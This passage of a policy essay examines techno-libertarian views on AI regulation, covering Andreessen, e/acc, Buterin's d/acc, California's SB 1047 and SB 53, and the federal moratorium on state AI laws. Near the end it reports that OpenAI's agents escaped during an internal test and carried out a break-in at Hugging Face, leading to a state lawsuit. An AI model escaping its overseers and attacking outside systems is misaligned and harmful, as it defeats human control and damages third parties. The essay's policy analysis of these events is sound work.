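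Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power, and it is a strong one. According to estimates compiled by Our World in Data, coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution. Countries that gave up nuclear plants and burned more coal had more deaths as a result. His account of where the precautionary principle came from is weaker. He wrote that it "was invented" to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which was largely concerned with air pollution.

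### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, introduced the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. Many places in the American South banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers had a steady financial interest in keeping the bans because they had no legal competitors on Sundays, and the two groups never had to meet. Stigler had explained regulation mostly by the interests of industry, and Yandle added an account of why the public goes along with it.

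Andreessen set the story of the Baptists and bootleggers during national Prohibition in the 1920s and applied it to AI. The Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open source. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave banking as an example. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers demanded laws to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. The banks did grow, but American banking had been consolidating for decades, and the government arranged mergers between large banks during the crisis.

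The theory helps explain who supports a rule, but it gives no reason to think that the Baptists are mistaken. Andreessen admitted this when he wrote that the pattern holds "even when the Baptists are right". He then called the fear of AI an apocalypse cult and said that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". Those remarks are about the people rather than their arguments, and he had already said that impugning motives was not enough. The theory is more useful for analyzing a bill. A rule does little for the bootleggers if it exempts startups or if its costs rise with a company's size.

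Yandle's theory, like Stigler's, also applies to opponents of regulation. Sincere believers in innovation make the moral case, and investors who would profit from the absence of rules fund the campaign. Jacobs remarked that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except his own, though his firm was investing heavily in AI.

### Effective accelerationism

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Hayek and George Gilder, a co-author of the 1994 Magna Carta for cyberspace. The first two names are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the anonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants markets to develop AI as fast as possible. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much work on AI safety. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum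 computing at Google and founded Extropic, a startup that designs AI chips.

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It goes like this:

1. Matter that receives a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and give it off as heat. They took this idea, called dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England.
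2. The universe therefore favors arrangements that use more energy. Living things are such arrangements, and intelligence helps them find more energy to use.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism moves resources to whichever of them use resources best, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
4. A population adapts faster when its members differ more. This is Fisher's theorem in genetics, by which average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variation in fitness. Regulation makes companies more alike and so slows adaptation.
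5. People should therefore speed the process up. It leads to a "technocapital singularity", in which intelligence spreads beyond the earth and probably beyond the human body.

The physics does not show that the universe prefers cities to deserts. Any path that a system can take is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as the same path in reverse, where *Q* is the heat it gives off, *T* the temperature of its surroundings and *k* a constant of nature. This means that changes which give off a lot of heat are hard to undo. A forest fire gives off heat far faster than the forest did, and the fire does not run in reverse to bring back the trees. A war that ended civilization would also satisfy the equation. England himself warned in 2015 that the idea "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", according to a comment on the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

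Even if the universe did favor such a future, nobody would have a duty to bring it about. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is to recycle her nutrients. If physics already makes the outcome likely, there is also little need for a movement to promote it. May had the same problem when he argued that nothing could stop crypto-anarchy and then campaigned for it.

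The argument for variation is stronger. A regulator who imposes one design on everybody can be wrong everywhere at once, and Jezos and bayeslord add that a system run from the top fails badly if the people at the top are corrupt. But selection works only when failures stay local and the rest can carry on. Variation improves restaurants because a bad one closes and its customers eat elsewhere, whereas a failure that reaches the whole population leaves nothing to select from.

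Andreessen and the founders of e/acc also disagree about what AI is. He said that it cannot have aims and that people will always be its masters. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", expected consciousness to move into machines, and thought later generations would find attachment to the human form as parochial as the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They reach the same conclusions about regulation, but his argument relies on AI staying a tool and theirs on its becoming something more, a difference his supporters seldom mention.

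### Little Tech and the 2024 election

In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz turned the argument into a political program in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They wrote that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, which they called Little Tech, and accused established companies of using regulatory capture to keep out new competitors (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They promised to support politicians who backed startups and oppose those who did not, "regardless of party", and to ignore every other issue. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that their firm helped fund, already worked the same way.

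Andreessen Horowitz managed about $42 billion at the time and had stakes in large companies as well as small ones. An a16z podcast had accused Google and Microsoft of wanting the government to stop AI "from being open", but in November 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint policy statement with Microsoft's two top executives. The statement opposed new AI rules unless their benefits outweighed their costs, which fits poorly with the charge that incumbents want rules.

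Later in July the two men announced on their podcast that they would support Donald Trump. They complained about the Securities and Exchange Commission's treatment of crypto, President Biden's order on AI, and his proposal that households worth more than $100 million pay a tax of at least 25% on their income, counting gains on assets they had not sold. According to the New York Times, as quoted in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the tax proposal led Andreessen to switch sides. He argued that founders would have to sell shares in young companies to pay tax on paper wealth, which is a real problem, though he would also have paid the tax himself. Horowitz, a friend of Kamala Harris, said in October that he would also donate to groups supporting her.

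That December Andreessen gave the journalist Bari Weiss a more alarming reason. He said Biden officials had told him and Horowitz in the spring that the government would closely control AI, that two or three large companies would run it, and that funding AI startups was pointless. When he objected that nobody could suppress mathematics, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War.

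Former officials have disputed this account, and the administration's public record does not match it. Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, but not to ask for permission. On July 30, 2024, the Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them. Andreessen could reply that officials say things in private that they would never publish, and the pressure on AT&T over the Clipper chip shows that this happens. It is also possible that an official predicted the AI industry would end up with two or three companies, and Andreessen mistook the prediction for a plan.

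Trump, whom Andreessen had supported, revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. He also made Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a White House adviser on AI. Federal review of frontier models still began in 2026.

### Whether AI disperses power

The techno-libertarian case depends on AI spreading power, and Andreessen offered an economic reason to think it will. He argued that a technology's owner makes the most money by selling it to everybody. Elon Musk, for example, started with an expensive sports car and used the profits to build cheaper ones. AI has spread even faster, with companies offering good chatbots for free within months. The manifesto also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create.

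Andreessen has turned out to be right about access, as more than a billion people now use AI. But social media has shown that access to a technology does not give people a say in how it is run. The LessWrong post *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply to Andreessen, says that power will shift to the owners of capital and whoever controls AI, and that nobody could argue otherwise. That is too confident, because the evidence is mixed.

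By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered the strongest public models, and the leading labs had stronger unreleased ones. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Even Andreessen's partner Chris Dixon asked on an a16z podcast whether a small set of companies would control AI, and said he was shocked at how closed it had become.

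But following the leaders is much cheaper than leading. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on the final training run of a strong open-weight model it released in December 2024, not counting earlier experiments or the purchase of chips. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, now trail the best closed ones by some months. This matters little for most purposes, since a small business can do nearly everything it needs with last spring's best model. It could matter a lot in hacking or weapons research, or if labs use their best models to build the next ones and the gap begins to widen. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether a leader could pull ahead this way, and the current lag doesn't settle the question.

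Buterin raised a danger that cheap access to AI does less to reduce. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and large empires could never watch all their subjects. He noted that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and feared that a political elite of 500 could use similar technology to keep control of a whole country. Robots would also fire on crowds that human soldiers might refuse to shoot. This should trouble libertarians more than market share does, because it concerns state power. Andreessen had made the same charge against China and thought the answer was for the West to win, but Buterin asked whether that meant trusting America to be good forever.

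### Buterin's alternative

Buterin published his essay six weeks after the manifesto and thanked Krishnan, then at Andreessen Horowitz, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for comments. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has made life enormously better and that delay is costly. But he denied that markets choose the right technologies by themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, he wrote, and solar power became cheap after decades of public concern and funding. He also thought AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may surpass ours.

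He found that many of his readers feared central control too. He asked people on three platforms to choose between giving one party a monopoly on a technology too dangerous to release freely and delaying it by ten years. He posed the question with three different monopolists, and large majorities chose the delay every time.

His own proposal is d/acc, in which the *d* stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, provided that they do not depend on a central authority. He took Switzerland as his model, where mountains have made invasion difficult and so helped a loose, local form of government to survive. He gave examples in several fields:

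- In biology, he favored air filters, virus-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, and vaccines that any country can make. A fund he supports, Balvi, pays for such work.
- In computing, he favored secure hardware and cryptography, which lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are.
- Against misinformation, he praised Community Notes, a system on Twitter that shows a correction only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful.
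- In the physical world, he wanted infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail.

Andreessen had also called for defensive uses of AI, but he wanted everything else to go as fast as possible too. Buterin's approach answers Bostrom's vulnerable world without the freedom tags, because if everyone breathes filtered air, a virus does less harm and the police need to watch fewer people. Its weakness is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and Buterin conceded that the line between offensive and defensive technology is not always clear. Defense can also be slow, because someone has to pay for filters and install them in millions of buildings, while an attacker needs to release a virus only once.

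People working on AI safety objected that Buterin's plan would take decades, while AI might surpass humans within about six years. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) accepted the point and asked which rules he would support if time were that short. He distrusted rules based on what a model cost to train, since DeepSeek had just shown how quickly such figures become outdated. He also thought that armed forces were the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from AI rules.

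Buterin's first choice was liability, starting with users, whereas Weil, the law professor, wants to put it mainly on developers. If users must pay for what their AI does, they will want tools that follow their intentions and will avoid agents that act on their own. Because many users could never pay for a disaster, Buterin would also hold liable the companies that build and deploy AI. He suggested making the owners of equipment liable too if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a reason to secure their systems. That might improve security a good deal, but it would punish some victims for being hacked.

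If liability were not enough, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a small trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, which would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Because the signatures would not identify particular machines, the three bodies could let all the machines run or none, but could not exempt a favored company or army. Laptops and phones would not need the chip.

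If the world's AI computing power triples each year, a 90% cut would set developers back about two years and a 99% cut about four. Buterin expected that what needs a supercomputer today would run on a laptop in about five years, so he meant the pause only to buy time for better defenses.

Techno-libertarians will see a problem with Buterin's proposed lock on AI chips. He wanted to avoid giving a few people opaque power over everyone, yet any one of the three bodies that must sign for the chips to keep running could halt most of the world's AI by refusing. That power would be hard to abuse for gain, since a body that withheld its signature would also stop its friends' machines. The lock cannot stop a government from building chips without it, so the design would still need inspectors and a treaty signed by both the United States and China.

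## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed it

In February 2024, four months after Andreessen listed "risk management" among his enemies, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make risk management a legal duty for the largest AI developers. The legislature passed it that August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of Wikipedia's article. Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

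### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. No existing model had reached the $100 million mark, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

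Computing gets cheaper over time, so a threshold based on operations alone would eventually cover small companies. Under SB 1047, if the price of computing halved, a training run of 10^26 operations that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million and fall outside the law. From 2027 a state agency could revise the number of operations, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of these:

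- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, including ones that other people might add later, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the plan and publish it, leaving out trade secrets and other sensitive details. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical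 harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, which is small beside a critical harm of $500 million. But the attorney general could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, so the total might have been much larger.

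An earlier version of the bill had been stricter. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board. He removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The state could no longer seek civil penalties for violations, such as skipped tests, that had caused neither harm nor imminent danger. Anthropic had asked for this last change, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that it greatly weakened the bill.

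### Who took which side

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator led the opposition to SB 1047. Google and Meta also strongly opposed the bill, and in mid-August no major AI company supported it, according to The Nation (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed it in a letter, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. This was consistent with the position of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had suggested federal licensing a year earlier. The opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI is evidence that SB 1047 was not a case of regulatory capture.

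Scientists also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, endorsed it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training models large enough to eventually fall under the bill, said California should probably pass it. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading labs signed a letter of support.

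Each side accused the other of having a financial interest. Li had founded a startup with money from a16z. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold safety testing and gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

Anthropic changed its position most. In July it declined to support the bill unless Wiener amended it. Wiener accepted several of the company's requests, which TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*.

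### Whether to regulate models or their uses

In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that American technology had succeeded because companies could research and publish freely and faced regulation only when they offered a product to consumers. In *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), free-market groups went further, calling the bill an application of the precautionary principle that would make developers "guarantee", before training a model, that nobody could misuse it.

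The critics were right that SB 1047 regulated models as well as their uses, but wrong that it required developers to guarantee safety. Even the earlier standard of reasonable assurance explicitly did not mean full or practical certainty. Developers would also have judged the risk themselves, without needing an official's permission to train or release a model. This approach is closer to negligence law, which requires the care a reasonable person would take, than to the precautionary principle.

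For everyday harms, a16z had a good case for regulating uses of AI rather than models. The same model can write a poem or unfairly reject a job applicant, so it makes sense to regulate the hiring decision. The firm also noted that federal law already punishes people who make weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. But those laws do little to stop someone who is willing to die, and they do not help when no user intended the harm. In both cases, the developer may be the only party able to prevent the harm.

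The a16z letter objected in particular that the bill would cover developers who never sold their models to the public. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a strong argument against this objection, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. A law that applied only to consumer products would not have covered it.

### The claims that alarmed founders

Until August, the bill required developers to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. Dozens of startup founders signed a letter, organized by Y Combinator, warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison and compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

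The founders' claim was false. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means lying deliberately, as on a tax return, and an honest prediction that turns out wrong is not a lie. The comparison with Ford fails for the same reason, since the crime would have been lying to the state about the car's safety.

a16z had put the claim more carefully, saying that a developer could go to jail for "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities. Its letter to Wiener added a reasonable point. Executives would have to swear to uncertain things, such as how much harm a model might do, and their lawyers would advise them to list every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates nearly useless. California law also treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as if it were a lie. An executive who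 swore that a model was safe would have taken a risk, though one who swore to what the tests had found would not. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases, and the clause was probably not worth the fear it caused. The bill that the legislature passed created no new crime.

Founders also heard that the bill would apply to them. In its letter, a16z called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised more than that. But raising $100 million is different from spending it on computing for one model, and a company that can spend that much on one model is not a small business.

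The letter also warned that three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and developers had trained those three from scratch. The letter also claimed that the bill would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, which Brookings attributed to a misreading of the word "developer". The August amendments settled the matter by writing the $10 million minimum into the bill, so that no agency could lower it.

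### Open weights and the off switch

People who want AI to spread power value open-weight models because no company or government can take them back once strangers have copies. For the same reason, these models worry people who fear a catastrophe and want somebody to be able to switch a dangerous model off. Better drafting could settle the other disputes about SB 1047, which were partly about wording, but it could not remove this conflict.

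Opponents said the shutdown duty, which they called a "kill switch", would end open release. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren of California warned that it would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models". Li made a similar claim. The June 20 text gave them some grounds, because it limited the duty to modified versions and copies "controlled by a developer" but also mentioned "a covered model" with no such limit. Wiener said he had never meant to include models that the developer no longer controlled, but Brookings found the wording ambiguous. In August he added the missing limit, and the opponents' claim was wrong from then on.

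The a16z letter compared the shutdown switch to a backdoor in encryption, which hackers could exploit as easily as officials. This was a good objection to the Clipper chip, which built the government's means of access into the telephones that used it. Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer could probably have met the shutdown requirement by being able to turn off the computers on which it ran the model, without hiding anything in the model itself.

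SB 1047 required an off switch only where one was fairly easy to provide. It also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. But nobody would have had an off switch for an open-weight model running on someone's own machines. The last chance to prevent harm from such a model was before its developer published it, so the rule about release mattered more to open-weight developers than the rule about shutdown.

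That rule required reasonable care to prevent critical harm from altered copies as well as from the original. Brookings reported that people could remove the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future model knew how to help a novice make a deadly virus, its trained refusals would offer little protection once the weights were public, and a jury might well decide that publishing them was unreasonable. Lofgren had warned that this liability would lead developers to stop releasing their models. Her prediction was realistic for the most dangerous models, which many of the bill's supporters did not want released.

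The bill would have changed little for most models. It did not cover any open-weight model that existed in 2024, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. The final definition of an altered copy also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it leaves out a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although the developer would still have had to test what such changes could do.

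A stronger objection is that SB 1047 would have restrained American companies more than Chinese ones. Wiener said the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, but a16z replied that the text included no such condition. A state also has little power over a foreign company that posts its model weights online. At its reported cost, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024 would have been far below the bill's threshold. SB 1047 might therefore have led American developers to publish less without keeping dangerous models away from Californians. This is an argument for federal or international rules, but Andreessen and Horowitz had also opposed President Biden's federal order on AI.

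### Whether the bill came too early

The House Science Committee Democrats also told the speaker of the California Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", and that the standards and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. The sponsors answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July 2024, and that the bill required developers to consider this guidance but not to follow it.

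The opponents' best argument in 2024 was that the science of AI safety testing was immature. Tests for dangerous abilities were crude, and an auditor cannot do much without an agreed standard to check against. But SB 1047 let developers design their own tests, which the leading labs had already promised the White House they would run, and it delayed the audits until 2026. The immaturity of the science also supports caution, because a danger that nobody can measure well is hard to rule out.

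### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the most libertarian arguments against the bill. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California might need to act alone if Congress did not, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

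Newsom gave two main objections in his veto message. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" without considering whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported.

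Newsom's point about smaller models looked stronger within three months, when DeepSeek matched much more expensive systems at a low reported cost. But if a rule misses some dangerous models, that is usually a reason to extend it, and he did not propose doing so. His second objection is weaker, since every safety duty in the bill concerned critical harm, and a company that used a covered model to summarize email would have had no duties. The veto message does not mention the lobbying against the bill or former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's opposition, so it does not show how much either influenced him.

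*A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) reports that Casado, an a16z partner who had helped lead the campaign against SB 1047, said in December 2024 that he no longer wanted to drive the debate about regulation. In 2025 his firm helped found Leading the Future to fight state AI laws.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of the group's leaders was Li, who had opposed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office says he based SB 53 on the group's recommendations. It became the first American law aimed specifically at developers of frontier models. It keeps SB 1047's safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but hardly limits what a lab may build or release.

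| | SB 1047 (final text, 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow it | Write, publish and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
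| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic supported SB 53. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that OpenAI told Newsom that labs should have to meet only federal standards, and that a16z suggested some Californian bills violated the Constitution by burdening commerce between states. Most of the arguments against SB 1047 did not apply to SB 53, which included no shutdown duty, no threat to open weights, no liability for what users did and few burdens on startups. The main remaining objection was that a state was making the rules at all, and this became more pressing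 for the industry when New York passed its own version, the RAISE Act.

### The first year of SB 53

The first accusation came within six weeks, when a watchdog group said that OpenAI had broken the law in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own published plan required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards applied only to models able to act autonomously in ways that this one could not, though it admitted that the plan's wording was "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Calvin, by then at the policy group Encode, replied that OpenAI should have admitted its failure or changed the plan before the release.

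Whoever was right, the dispute exposed a weakness in SB 53. The law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, so the company that promises least, or most vaguely, is safest from penalties. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would have partly fixed this by letting a court compare a developer's plan with those of similar companies.

The attack on Hugging Face was the more serious test. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI missed signs in the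 preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Unlike SB 53, they allow Bonta to seek an order changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of profits from the practices he calls risky. Opponents of SB 1047 could take this as support for their view that existing law was enough. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and public nuisance law doesn't specify how a lab should contain an experimental model. Cryptocurrency companies complained about a similar lack of guidance when the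 SEC sued them instead of writing rules.

Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. If the models were large enough to be covered, OpenAI would have needed security measures and a way to shut the models down in place before training began, and an auditor would have been checking both by 2026. But the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. A court would have had to decide whether a test in an environment with such weak barriers was reasonable. The 72-hour reporting deadline would have helped little, because it began only when a developer learned of an incident.

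Wiener later called for more than SB 53 requires. After the year's incidents, he and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called the behavior of AI agents "a warning shot to us all", according to his office. They asked the frontier labs to immediately negotiate a limit on the pace of development, with outside experts verifying that each company complied.

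## The campaign to block state AI laws

By the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, opponents of state AI laws had moved their campaign to Washington, where they wanted Congress to preempt, or override, those laws. This is an awkward request from techno-libertarians, who usually distrust central power. They can answer that a federal ban on state rules leaves less government overall, and that the total matters more than which level of government regulates. But that argument holds only while the federal government regulates AI lightly. With sole authority over AI, it could also regulate heavily, and companies could not escape by moving to another state.

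### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The last term would have covered software that helps decide who gets a job or a home, according to *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). The House passed the package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025).

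Preemption usually removes state laws that conflict with a federal one. Hung (2026) points out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the House clause would have removed state AI laws even where no federal law conflicted with them, and that it offered no federal oversight in their place. His example is Portland, Oregon, which limits private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public.

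Earlier that month Senator Ted Cruz had asked technology executives at a hearing whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had suggested federal licensing two years before, said he was not sure what the phrase meant but wanted a single "light touch" federal framework. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the idea to the restraint that had helped early internet commerce. Congress had done something similar in 1998, when it barred states from taxing internet access for three years. It kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The House clause was much broader than that ban on a few kinds of tax, because it would have blocked almost every state rule aimed at AI.

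Republicans planned to pass the package by budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to budget matters. A plain ban on state laws would probably have broken that limit, so Cruz's committee made it a condition on funding instead. States that regulated AI could lose their share of $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. An even split would have been $10 million a state, so on that reading California could have kept its laws at little cost.

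Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted general laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, warned that the phrase would lead to more lawsuits and uncertainty and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favored the moratorium, thought the exemption better protected those laws.

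Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

The margin overstates opposition to the provision. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and once the compromise had collapsed, its other supporters had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to fail. Ten Republican senators had said in May that they were sympathetic to a national framework. The vote is better evidence that few senators would defend blocking state laws without federal rules to replace them.

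### Why many conservatives opposed it

Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The Republicans who opposed it had several different reasons.

Some objected to the loss of state power. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, often called the Senate's leading libertarian, said blocking state AI laws would prevent states from experimenting. South Carolina's Republican attorney general, Alan Wilson, called it "federal overreach" that would restrict states without giving clear direction. Cochrane complained in a Fox News opinion piece, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, that it undermined federalism and offered no federal guardrails. The federalist objection is about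 who should decide, so even people who think most AI laws are foolish can hold it.

Others distrusted large technology companies. Blackburn said the provision could let them keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate a performer's voice. In *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews also quotes her listing bills on online privacy and AI imitations that Congress had failed to pass while states acted. Cantwell called the moratorium "Section 230 on steroids" because she thought it would shield AI and social media companies from state rules as well as lawsuits.

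A group of Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision, as did a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the package, said she had not known the clause was in it and would oppose the final version if the clause remained. Her opposition mattered because the House had passed the package by a single vote. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

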